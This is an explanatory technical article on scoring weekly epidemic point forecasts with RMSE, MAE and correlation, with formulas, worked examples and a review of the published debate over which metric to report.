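# Scoring weekly epidemic forecasts with RMSE, MAE and correlation

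## From daily forecasts to three weekly scores

Epidemic forecasts estimate how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die from an infectious disease over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use them to plan beds, staff and supplies. Modelling groups produce them in several ways, including equations for how an infection spreads through a population, statistical extrapolation and machine learning. When each forecast is a single number, researchers usually score it against the real figures with one or more of three measures: root mean squared error (RMSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and the Pearson correlation (correlation for short). Each measure condenses months of forecasts into one figure, but the three can rank the same forecasts differently, so the choice of measure can determine which model looks best.

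### What forecasters predict, and against what

Most forecasts target incident counts, meaning cases, deaths or hospital admissions newly reported in a period, rather than the running total. Influenza is a partial exception because many patients never take a test. Surveillance systems therefore often track the number of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (roughly, fever with a cough or sore throat) or its share of all visits. Targets also change over time. FluSight, the forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), targeted influenza-like illness from the 2014/15 season to 2019/20 and hospital admissions from 2021/22, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. CDC's *flu forecasting* now covers both new admissions and the weekly percentage of emergency department visits due to flu.

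A point forecast is a single predicted number for one of these quantities, without a statement of uncertainty. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anhui Province in eastern China. Its model predicted 1,162 influenza cases for each of the six weeks from 26 May 2025. The province recorded 1,247, 1,095, 1,057, 1,109, 1,101 and 908. The model also produced a prediction interval for each week, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. This interval widened from 943–1,381 in the first week to 626–1,698 in the sixth. RMSE, MAE and correlation compare the recorded counts with the point forecasts and do not use the intervals.

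The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast predicts. It is one week for the first of the Anhui numbers and six weeks for the last. Horizons of 1 to 4 weeks are common, but some papers use much shorter or longer ones. *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* (Ezzat, Malek and colleagues, 2026) predicts COVID-19 cases for the next day, while *TERN* (Nagashima and Funayama, 2026) predicts influenza counts up to 15 weeks ahead.

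Forecasts are compared with the "ground truth", which means the reported figures. Reports arrive late and agencies correct their mistakes, so the count for a given week may depend on when somebody downloads it. Ma and Yang (2022), in *COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States*, scored their forecasts against a Johns Hopkins University series that its curators corrected retrospectively. But they fed their models an unrevised series from the New York Times, which is closer to what a forecaster would have had at the time.

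An RMSE of 500 deaths is hard to interpret without the RMSE of a trivial method for comparison. The usual choice is the persistence forecast, or naive forecast, which predicts the latest observed week's value for every future week. It uses no epidemiology, but it performs reasonably well at short horizons because counts often change only modestly from one week to the next. It becomes less accurate as the horizon grows. In South African influenza data, *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing* found that the national RMSE of persistence rose from 0.47 one week ahead to more than 1.0 by the fourth week.

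A seasonal naive forecast is a different baseline, which repeats the value from the same week or month of the previous year. It is sometimes much stronger than the plain naive forecast. Nagashima and Funayama found that, on influenza data from Japan and US regions, it outperformed every published graph neural network (a type of model that links neighbouring regions) at 10 and 15 weeks ahead.

*Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) compares its models of daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus with three simple baselines. The first repeats the last day's count for the next seven days, the second repeats the average of the last seven days, and the third copies each weekday's count from the week before. Summed over the seven days, the second and third both give last week's total, which is the weekly persistence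 forecast. The first gives seven times the last day's count, which will be far too low if that day was a Sunday with few reported cases.

### The scoring steps

Many models make daily forecasts, but evaluators score them by week, largely because daily reports vary with the working week as well as with the epidemic. Converting daily forecasts to weekly scores takes four steps, which Ma and Yang followed for US COVID-19 deaths at horizons of 1 to 4 weeks.

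1. Add the seven daily forecasts for a week. If a model predicts 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8 cases, its weekly forecast is 60.
2. Add the seven observed values for the same dates. If the reports show 14, 16, 17, 15, 18, 12 and 8 cases, the observed week is 100.
3. Choose one forecast horizon and line up the two weekly series, so that each forecast total stands beside the observed total for the week it was meant to predict.
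4. Compute RMSE, MAE and correlation over all the weeks in that pair of series. Then go back to step 3 for the next horizon.

Steps 1 and 2 together are weekly aggregation. The evaluator adds up the daily values before taking the error. Komodromos and colleagues report an MAE of this kind, which subtracts the summed forecast from the summed observation, alongside an MAE that averages the errors of the individual days. These are different quantities on different scales, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one a table contains.

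A model that forecasts 28 days ahead produces four weekly totals per run, and if it runs every week, the totals from successive runs overlap. To score the two-week horizon in step 3, the evaluator takes the second total from each run and joins them into a series. Each point therefore comes from a different run, made with one more week of data than the run before. The series is easy to mistake for a single forecast when plotted against the observations, but its points were never issued together. The six Anhui numbers, by contrast, were all issued on one date and cover six horizons.

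Every model also has to be scored on the same weeks. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* scores each horizon separately and, within each set of inputs, evaluates all models on the same target dates. Otherwise, a model with no forecasts for the worst weeks of a wave would benefit from missing them.

### The three formulas

Let $T$ be the number of weeks in the comparison, $y_t$ the observed total in week $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast total for that week at the chosen horizon. The error in week $t$ is $\hat{y}_t - y_t$, which is negative when the forecast was too low. Then

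$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\hat{y}_t - y_t\right|$$

$$\text{Correlation} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - m_{\hat{y}})(y_t - m_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - m_{\hat{y}})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - m_y)^2}}$$

where $m_{\hat{y}}$ is the average of the forecast series and $m_y$ the average of the observed series. The sign $\sum$ means "add up over all weeks", and the vertical bars mean "ignore the minus sign".

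RMSE is the square root of the average squared weekly error. Taking the square root returns the result to cases (or deaths, or admissions) per week. MAE is the average of the weekly errors, ignoring their signs. Both are zero for a perfect forecast and have no upper limit, and lower is better.

Correlation compares each series with its own average, whereas RMSE and MAE subtract observations from forecasts. The numerator grows when the two series are above their averages in the same weeks and below them in the same weeks. The denominator rescales the result to a unitless number between -1 and 1, where higher is better. If either series never changes, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. The Anhui forecast is the same number in all six weeks, so it has no correlation, although its MAE is 104 cases and its RMSE is 125.

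Some papers, including those on Anhui and Jiangxi, report $R^2$, the coefficient of determination. In forecast evaluation, $R^2$ generally compares a model's squared errors with those of a flat line at the observed average. Unlike the square of the correlation, it can be negative. One of the component models in Anhui had an $R^2$ of -3.66 on its own training data.

### Three forecasts of one wave

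Suppose an outbreak produces 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 cases in five successive weeks, and three models have each forecast those weeks at the same horizon. Forecast A has the right shape but is 40% too low every week. Forecast B is perfect except at the peak. Forecast C is off by 50 cases every week, sometimes above and sometimes below. The best value for each metric is in bold.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | RMSE | MAE | Correlation |
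|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | | | |
| Forecast A | 60 | 120 | 240 | 120 | 60 | 91.2 | 80 | **1.000** |
| Forecast B | 100 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 67.1 | **30** | 0.913 |
| Forecast C | 150 | 150 | 450 | 150 | 150 | **50** | 50 | 0.913 |

B is the easiest to check by hand because its only error is 150 cases in week 3. Over five weeks, the MAE is 150/5 = 30. The RMSE is the square root of 22,500/5 = 4,500, or 67.1. For the correlation, B averages 170 cases a week, and its weekly differences from that average are -70, 30, 80, 30 and -70. The observed series averages 200, with differences of -100, 0, 200, 0 and -100. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 30,000. The squared differences add up to 18,000 for B and 60,000 for the observed series. Dividing 30,000 by the square root of 18,000 × 60,000, about 32,863,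 gives a correlation of 0.913.

From best to worst, the forecasts rank C, B, A by RMSE and B, C, A by MAE. Forecast A has the largest errors by both measures but a perfect correlation, while B and C tie exactly for second on correlation.

A, B and C are all credible forecasts, since each beats a one-week-ahead persistence forecast on every metric over weeks 2 to 5. The persistence forecast repeats the previous week's count, so it would have predicted 100, 200, 400 and 200 cases, with an RMSE of 158.1, an MAE of 150 and a correlation of about -0.05.

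The choice isn't obvious from the numbers either. A hospital that wanted to know the height of the peak would do best with C, which predicts 450 cases against an actual 400, while A and B fall short by 160 and 150. But C stays flat from week 1 to week 2, when the actual count doubled, so it would have given no early warning. A rises and falls in the right weeks, but a hospital relying on it would have been short of beds every week.

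### The metrics in current papers

*Inter- and Intra-Series Embeddings Fusion Network for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described RMSE and correlation as widely used in epidemic forecasting, which is still a fair description. Nagashima and Funayama used the same pair in September 2026, on the same three influenza data sets from Japan and the United States. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (November 2026) measures the accuracy of its point forecasts with MAE and RMSE, and adds other scores for the prediction intervals. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic data sets for testing models, also reports MAE and RMSE, along with two scale-free measures, on the grounds that many conventional measures can mislead depending on the data.

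Real models produce the same kind of disagreement as the invented numbers for A, B and C. *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Combination* (2025) applies all three scores to weekly Japanese data. One graph neural network, EpiGNN, had the lowest RMSE at horizons of 2, 5 and 8 weeks, while another, ColaGNN, did better on MAE at most horizons.

A sharper case comes from Saudi Arabia, where Alahmadi, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) tested models on monthly influenza A counts in *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence*. Their hybrid model had the lowest RMSE and MAE, but the two metrics disagreed on whether a standard statistical model with seasonal and weather terms beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's counts. The statistical model had a lower RMSE (219.2 against 239.5) but a higher MAE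 (194.1 against 137.2). The test period was only six months, so one or two bad months could account for the reversal.

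## RMSE and MAE: squared and absolute penalties

RMSE and MAE use the same weekly errors but weight them differently. MAE counts each error in proportion to its size, while RMSE squares it first, so an error three times as large counts nine times as much. One week with an error of 150 deaths adds 22,500 to the sum of squares, as much as nine weeks with errors of 50. Under MAE, it adds only as much as three such weeks. RMSE takes the square root after averaging, so the root does not undo the weighting.

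Large errors in epidemic forecasts tend to cluster around the peak, for two reasons. First, counts are highest there, so a model that is wrong by a fixed percentage misses by the most cases. Forecast A in the previous section was 40% too low in each of five weeks, and its peak week accounts for 40% of the total absolute error but 62% of the total squared error. Second, many models extrapolate, and extrapolation fails when the trend turns. In the same invented wave, a model that projected one more doubling after the peak of 400 would have predicted 800 cases for a week that had 200. Its error of 600 would count as much as 12 errors of 50 under MAE and 144 under RMSE.

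The Anhui influenza forecast has the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Its constant prediction was within 105 cases of the actual count for five weeks, then overshot by 254 in the sixth. That week accounts for 41% of the absolute error and 69% of the squared error.

A ranking by RMSE can therefore depend on a few weeks or, when it pools many series, on a few series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* describes a well-known case from the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect.

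### How far apart the two numbers can be

Write $e_t$ for the error in week $t$. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, gives an identity that links the two metrics:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of } |e_t|$$

It is the formula for a variance (the average square minus the squared average), rearranged. A variance cannot be negative, so RMSE is never smaller than MAE. The two are equal only when every week's error has the same size, as in forecast C, where both were 50.

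There is also an upper limit. Over $T$ weeks, the absolute errors add up to $T \times \text{MAE}$. Squaring that total gives the sum of the squared errors plus a set of cross-products, none of them negative, so the sum of squared errors is at most $(T \times \text{MAE})^2$. Dividing by $T$ and taking the square root gives the right-hand side of

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{T} \times \text{MAE}$$

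RMSE reaches this limit when all the error falls in one week. Forecast B missed only the peak, so its RMSE of 67.1 is √5 times its MAE of 30. Over 52 weeks, RMSE can be at most 7.2 times MAE. Chen and Nguyen (2026) also prove a tighter limit of $\sqrt{T/2}$ times MAE in *When Error Metrics Contradict* for errors that sum to zero, because undershoots in other weeks must then cancel a large overshoot.

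RMSE cannot be less than MAE for the same forecasts, so comparing the two is a quick way to check published tables for errors. Chen and Nguyen applied this check to a 2025 paper in *Artificial Intelligence Review* and found an RMSE of 0.1531 beside an MAE of 1.2589 for the same model and data. They report the same error in four earlier papers from the same group.

The ratio of RMSE to MAE indicates how unevenly the error is spread. For normally distributed errors centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, RMSE is $\sigma$ and MAE is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, so the ratio is about 1.25. The ratio is higher for errors that follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. With scale $b$, MAE is $b$ and RMSE is $b\sqrt{2}$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

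| Pattern of errors | RMSE / MAE |
|---|---|
| Same size every week | 1.00 |
| Uniform (all sizes up to a limit equally likely) | 1.15 |
| Normal | 1.25 |
| Laplace | 1.41 |
| All the error in one week out of 52 | 7.21 |

*Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends the ratio of the two measures as a diagnostic because it can separate thin-tailed errors from normal and heavy-tailed ones.

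The ratio of RMSE to MAE also helps explain why the two metrics disagreed in the Saudi influenza comparison by Alahmadi and colleagues. The statistical model had the lower RMSE and a ratio of 1.13, while the seasonal naive forecast had the lower MAE and a ratio of 1.75. A reader can therefore infer from the published scores alone that the statistical model's errors were broadly similar in size from month to month, whereas repeating last year's counts gave some much smaller errors and at least one large one.

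The ratio is unreliable when there are few weeks. The Anhui forecast has a ratio of 1.20, slightly below the normal value, even though one week accounted for most of its squared error. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In five sets of only four errors, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. With about 100 errors or more, the RMSE stayed within 5% of the true value and the MAE settled at 0.80. For very small samples, they suggest printing the errors themselves, which would be sensible for a six-week forecast too.

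### The forecast each metric rewards

A forecaster who knows the metric in advance can choose a number to suit it. Suppose the forecaster's belief about next week's deaths, $Y$, is a probability distribution with mean $m$, and the forecast is $x$. The expected squared error is

$$E(Y - x)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (m - x)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when $x = m$. The mean is therefore the best forecast under squared error, and so under RMSE.

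Raising the forecast $x$ by a small step increases the absolute error by that step if the outcome is below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is above. Raising $x$ therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above $x$ than below it. These chances are equal at the median, so the median minimizes the expected absolute error.

In a symmetric distribution the mean and median are equal, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. Beliefs about epidemics are rarely symmetric, because a count cannot fall below zero but can double several times. For example, a forecaster's belief might be lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the count is normally distributed, with a median of 100 deaths and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% prediction interval then runs from about 21 to 480, and the long upper tail raises the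 mean to $100 \times e^{0.8^2/2}$, or about 138. The table gives the long-run scores the forecaster should expect from each choice if the belief is right.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | **79.4** | 135.7 | -37.7 |
| 137.7 (mean) | 85.6 | **130.4** | **0** |

Both rows come from the same belief and the same epidemiology. The first forecaster would come out ahead in a paper that reports MAE, and the second in a paper that reports RMSE. Reporting the median also means predicting 27% fewer deaths in total than will occur on average, and a planner who is buying supplies for a whole season might care about that more than about either score. (Medians cause a further problem when forecasters add days into weeks, which a later section covers.)

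The conflict grows with uncertainty. At a log-scale standard deviation of 0.2, the mean is only 2% above the median, but at 1.0 it is 65% above. So the choice of metric should matter little for a confident forecast one week ahead and much more for a forecast four weeks ahead.

Minimising MAE can also be a problem for small places. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) describes the same problem for shop products that sell only occasionally. Sales are zero on most days, so the median is zero, and a forecaster who minimises MAE will predict no sales. A county that records no deaths in more than half of its weeks is in the same position. A forecast of zero deaths is useless there, but it has the lowest expected MAE unless something indicates which weeks will be worse.

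Rostami-Tabar adds that the same logic applies to training. A model fitted by minimising squared error learns to predict means, while one fitted by minimising absolute error learns to predict medians. If a researcher trains one neural network on squared error and another on absolute error, then ranks them by MAE, the first is at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it captures the epidemic.

Gneiting (2009) concludes from this, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, that asking for "some" point forecast and then scoring it with "some" function is "not a meaningful endeavor". He illustrates the point with a simulated asset price whose daily fluctuations depend on its recent volatility. Three forecasters predict it one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process and always reports the true mean for the next day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always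 predicts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | 19.24 |

Relative error here is the size of the miss divided by the forecast, which rewards high forecasts. The pessimist, who knows nothing, narrowly beats the statistician on MAE because the distribution is skewed. Its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so a constant forecast close to zero has a slightly lower absolute error than the exact mean. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge but reports the median when the score is absolute error. This forecaster's MAE is 0.86, lower than the pessimist's.

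Gneiting accepts two remedies. The organiser can announce the scoring function beforehand, or can ask for a specific feature of the forecaster's distribution, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that is "consistent" with it, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that feature honestly. By this standard, when forecasters' distributions are skewed, a table that ranks one set of point forecasts by both RMSE and MAE is fair on at most one of the two measures.

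That is right in principle, though the asset price example exaggerates the effect. In the lognormal example, where the forecast is already quite uncertain, reporting the wrong feature raises MAE by 8% or RMSE by 4%. Differences of that size are too small to rank an ignorant forecaster above a good one, but they could easily reverse the order of two good ones.

### The dispute over which to report

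Earth scientists have also debated the two metrics, starting from a different complaint. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an "inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error" because it depends on the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary, and the number of errors. They illustrated this with invented sets of four errors, all with an MAE of 2. The RMSE ranged from 2, when all four errors were 2, to 4, when three forecasts were perfect and the fourth had an error of 8.

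Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) noted in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported* that RMSE "erratically" overstates the typical error and can rise while MAE falls. They plotted both metrics for rainfall estimates at weather stations across South America and found no steady relation between them. They recommended that researchers stop using RMSE as a measure of average error and publish MAE with the sample size.

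MAE is by definition the average size of a miss, so its advocates are right to prefer it for measuring that. Their complaint about sample size is weaker. For a given MAE, the maximum possible RMSE rises with the number of errors, but RMSE itself does not have to rise. In Chai and Draxler's simulation it stayed at 1.00 as the sample grew from 100,000 errors to a million. A longer period is, as Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura say, more likely to contain extreme values, so an evaluation that runs from summer into a winter wave will usually show a higher RMSE than one that covers only the summer, and usually a higher MAE as well.

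Chai and Draxler replied that the four-error example only proves that RMSE and MAE are different quantities, since MAE can also vary while RMSE stays fixed. They argued that RMSE is the better summary when errors are normal and unbiased, because it then equals the standard deviation and so describes the whole distribution of errors. They also argued that giving large errors extra weight usually makes differences between models easier to see. Finally, they corrected Willmott and colleagues' claim that statistics based on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The mean squared error does break this rule, but its square root, RMSE, does not.

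Chai and Draxler said outright that they did not consider RMSE superior, and they recommended reporting several metrics, so the dispute was narrower than it looks. A referee pointed this out in the published review of Hodson's 2022 paper on the subject. Hodson replied that Chai and Draxler had still listed several reasons to prefer RMSE and had not explained when MAE would be better.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, tries to settle the matter with probability theory. Neither metric is inherently better, he argues, because each is the right one for a particular distribution of errors. The argument uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the data actually observed. If the errors are independent and normal with constant standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the likelihood is

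$$\log L = -T\log\sigma - \frac{T}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2$$

The forecasts enter only through the sum of squared errors, so the model with the lowest RMSE is also the most likely one. If the errors are independent and Laplace with constant scale $b$, it becomes

$$\log L = -T\log(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|e_t|$$

and the most likely model is the one with the lowest MAE. When it is unclear which distribution applies, Hodson recommends computing both likelihoods and comparing them.

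That comparison requires only the two published scores, because the best-fitting $\sigma$ is the RMSE and the best-fitting $b$ is the MAE. Substituting them shows that the Laplace distribution fits better whenever RMSE/MAE exceeds $\sqrt{2e/\pi}$, or about 1.32, where $e$ is the constant 2.718. This threshold lies between the normal and Laplace values in the table of ratios.

The rule is awkward to apply to the Saudi forecasts because it selects, for each model, the metric on which that model wins. The statistical model's ratio of 1.13 suggests normal errors and therefore RMSE, while the seasonal naive forecast's ratio of 1.75 suggests Laplace errors and therefore MAE. Hodson says that comparing models with different error distributions requires the full likelihoods. Here the likelihoods favour the seasonal naive forecast by a factor of about three, which is weak evidence from six months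 of data.

### Epidemic errors and the likelihood argument

Both derivations assume that the errors are independent and that their typical size never changes. Weekly epidemic errors usually violate both assumptions.

Weekly errors are not independent, because a model that misses the start of a wave tends to be too low for several weeks in a row, and one that misses the peak tends to stay too high. A second referee of Hodson's paper raised this problem for time series in general, where errors are likely to be "strongly autocorrelated", meaning that each resembles the one before. Hodson replied that likelihood methods can handle it but that it was perhaps too advanced for a short paper. The problem is hard to set aside for an epidemic, because 52 weekly errors from a year with three waves may hold little more information than three independent successes or failures. The formulas still multiply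 52 probabilities as if the weeks were independent, so any resulting preference between two models, or between two metrics, will look far more certain than it is.

Changes in the size of the errors over time are a bigger problem for the rule. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed each week, with a standard deviation of 10 deaths in 40 quiet weeks and 100 deaths in 12 weeks of a wave. Over the year, its expected MAE is about 25 and its RMSE about 49. The ratio is 2.0, above the threshold of 1.32, so the rule would select the Laplace distribution and MAE even though every error came from a normal distribution. A high ratio in epidemic data may therefore only reflect a wave during the period.

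The likelihood argument doesn't support RMSE either if the errors are normal but their size varies, because the correct likelihood divides each error by the standard deviation for its own week before squaring. In this example, a miss of 100 during the wave would then count the same as a miss of 10 in a quiet week. RMSE doesn't scale the errors this way, so the 12 wave weeks supply 97% of the expected squared error (and 75% of the absolute error).

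Hodson discusses the same difficulty in models of river flow, whose errors also grow with the quantity being predicted. One of his remedies is to take logarithms first, but he warns that this fails badly when zeros are common. A later section examines the advantages and drawbacks of scoring epidemic forecasts on a log scale.

The result about means and medians still holds when errors are dependent or vary in size, because it applies to each week separately. In Gneiting's simulation, the volatility changed daily. The result also suggests a different way to choose between the metrics. Hodson asks which model most probably produced the data, but a health agency more often needs to know which forecast would have led to the least harm, so the penalty should resemble the harm an error causes. If a hospital has 50 spare beds, the first 50 unexpected patients are an inconvenience and the next 100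 are an emergency, so the harm grows faster than the error and RMSE is the closer match. If an agency is ordering test kits and can buy more at the same price, the cost is roughly proportional to the error and MAE is closer. Both metrics penalize forecasts that are too high and too low equally, though the consequences are seldom equal in either case.

### Peaks are not outliers

The most common argument for MAE is that it is robust, meaning that a few extreme values do not distort it much. Hodson relates that the statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1920 that squared error was best for normally distributed errors, but let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote. Eddington noted that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

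Whether a metric should weight outliers heavily depends on what caused them. Some extreme weeks in epidemic data are reporting artifacts. If a health department clears a backlog and reports two months of deaths in one week, no model should have predicted the spike, but RMSE squares the resulting error and penalizes every model heavily. The spike may also change the models' ranking, since a model that happened to forecast too high that week will benefit. MAE reduces these effects, although correcting the data would be better.

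The peak of a wave, by contrast, is a real event, and it is often the main reason anyone wanted a forecast. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura object that squaring gives outliers "more weight than they may deserve", but in a hospital admissions series the peak weeks may deserve more weight than the rest. Hodson notes that measures based on the median deviation resist outliers even better than MAE does, but forecast B has a median absolute error of zero despite its miss at the peak. Chai and Draxler suggest that, when using RMSE, it may be justifiable to discard errors several orders of magnitude larger than the others. Discarding the error at a peak would be just as unsuitable as scoring the forecast by its median error.

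Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2021), in *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting*, include this weakness among the open problems of evaluation. EpiBench is a proposed set of shared tests for automated forecasting methods, and its prototype used MAE to score COVID-19 forecasts for US states and counties one to four weeks ahead. Srivastava et al. describe MAE as the CDC's preferred measure for point forecasts. But they also reproduce plots by Steve McConnell, who ran his own evaluations of COVID-19 death forecasts, to illustrate that MAE can give a low error to an intuitively worse result.

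MAE can favor a forecast that misses an epidemic wave over one that tracks it. Suppose a county reports 50 cases a week for nine weeks, followed by a wave of 200, 400 and 200. One model predicts 50 every week. Another is 60 cases too high every week but rises and falls on time, reaching 460 at the peak. The flat forecast has an MAE of 54 and the other has an MAE of 60, because the flat forecast's nine weeks without error offset its large errors during the wave. RMSE puts them in the opposite order, at 118 and 60, as most hospital managers would.

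However, switching to RMSE does not always help. In the five-week wave of 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 cases, a forecast with the right height and shape that arrives one week late is 100, 100, 200, 400 and 200. Its MAE is 120 and its RMSE is 141, while a flat line at 200 has an MAE of 80 and an RMSE of 110. The late forecast is penalized twice, once for missing the real peak and again for predicting one a week later, so the flat line has the lower error on both metrics even though it shows no epidemic.

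## Correlation: credit for shape, none for level

Unlike RMSE and MAE, correlation takes no account of a forecast's level or the size of its swings.

The proof takes a few lines. Replace every forecast $\hat{y}_t$ with $a + b\hat{y}_t$, where $a$ is any constant and $b$ is any positive number. The average forecast becomes $a + b\,m_{\hat{y}}$, so the difference between each week's forecast and the average becomes

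$$(a + b\hat{y}_t) - (a + b\,m_{\hat{y}}) = b(\hat{y}_t - m_{\hat{y}})$$

The constant $a$ has dropped out. In the formula for correlation, $b$ now multiplies the numerator and $b^2$ appears under a square root in the denominator, so a positive $b$ cancels too, while a negative $b$ reverses the sign of the correlation. A model therefore scores 1 if every week it forecasts exactly half the actual number of deaths, ten times the actual number, or 1,000 more than the actual number. Forecast A, which was 40% too low every week, is the case $a = 0$ and $b = 0.6$.

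Google Flu Trends, a service Google later discontinued, estimated current influenza activity from search volumes, ahead of the CDC's reports. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, scored it against the CDC's figures for influenza-like illness. In the 2012/13 season its RMSE was 4.5 times that of a persistence forecast and its MAE was 5.0 times as high, largely because it overshot. But its correlation was 0.926, against 0.924 for persistence, so the two looked equally good by correlation alone.

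### How correlation enters RMSE

Correlation and RMSE are linked by an identity. Let $s_{\hat{y}}$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the forecast and observed series, and $r$ their correlation. The error in any week splits into two parts:

$$\hat{y}_t - y_t = (m_{\hat{y}} - m_y) + \left[(\hat{y}_t - m_{\hat{y}}) - (y_t - m_y)\right]$$

The first part is the bias, which is the same every week. The part in square brackets averages zero over the whole period, so the cross-product vanishes when the error is squared and averaged. What remains is the squared bias plus the average square of the bracket. That average equals the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is $r\,s_{\hat{y}}\,s_y$. The mean squared error (MSE), which is RMSE before taking the square root, is therefore

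$$\text{MSE} = (m_{\hat{y}} - m_y)^2 + s_{\hat{y}}^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\hat{y}}\,s_y$$

The variances here are sums of squares divided by $T$. Many statistical packages divide by $T - 1$ instead, and then the two sides do not quite match. For the three invented forecasts, the terms are:

| | Squared bias | Forecast variance | Observed variance | $2\,r\,s_{\hat{y}}\,s_y$ | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
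| Forecast A | 6,400 | 4,320 | 12,000 | 14,400 | 8,320 | 91.2 |
| Forecast B | 900 | 3,600 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4,500 | 67.1 |
| Forecast C | 100 | 14,400 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 2,500 | 50.0 |

Most of A's error is bias, which correlation ignores. B and C have the same correlation, but C's MSE is 2,000 lower. C's smaller bias accounts for 800 of that. The other 1,200 comes from its larger swings, which are closer in size to those of the real wave.

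Murphy published a decomposition of this kind in 1988, for weather forecasts. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, restate it for models of river flow. Dividing the MSE by the observed variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives $R^2$, the comparison with a flat line at the observed average, and Murphy's version splits this into

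$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_{\hat{y}}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_{\hat{y}} - m_y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

The second term penalizes swings of the wrong size, and the third penalizes bias. For forecast A, the first term is a perfect 1, and subtracting 0.16 for its swings and 0.53 for its bias gives an $R^2$ of 0.31. For B and C, the first term is 0.83, and the final $R^2$ values are 0.63 and 0.79, respectively.

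Neither penalty can be negative, so $r^2$ is the highest $R^2$ a forecast could reach with its level and swings perfectly corrected. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded that a squared correlation should be considered a measure of potential rather than actual skill. They were writing about a version of correlation that weather forecasters calculate from departures from the historical average.

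### Why RMSE favours flattened waves

Suppose a forecast has no bias. Rearranging the identity gives

$$\text{MSE} = (s_{\hat{y}} - r\,s_y)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,s_y^2$$

Stretching or shrinking the forecast around its average changes $s_{\hat{y}}$ but not $r$. Only the first term changes, and it is zero when $s_{\hat{y}} = r\,s_y$. So for a given correlation between 0 and 1, RMSE is lowest when the forecast varies only $r$ times as much as the truth. Gupta and colleagues derive the same result and warn that a model tuned this way will tend to underestimate peaks and overestimate low values.

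The table compares the flattened forecast with one that has swings of the right size. RMSE is in multiples of the observed standard deviation, so a flat line at the observed average would score 1.

| Correlation | RMSE with swings $r$ times the real size | RMSE with full-size swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

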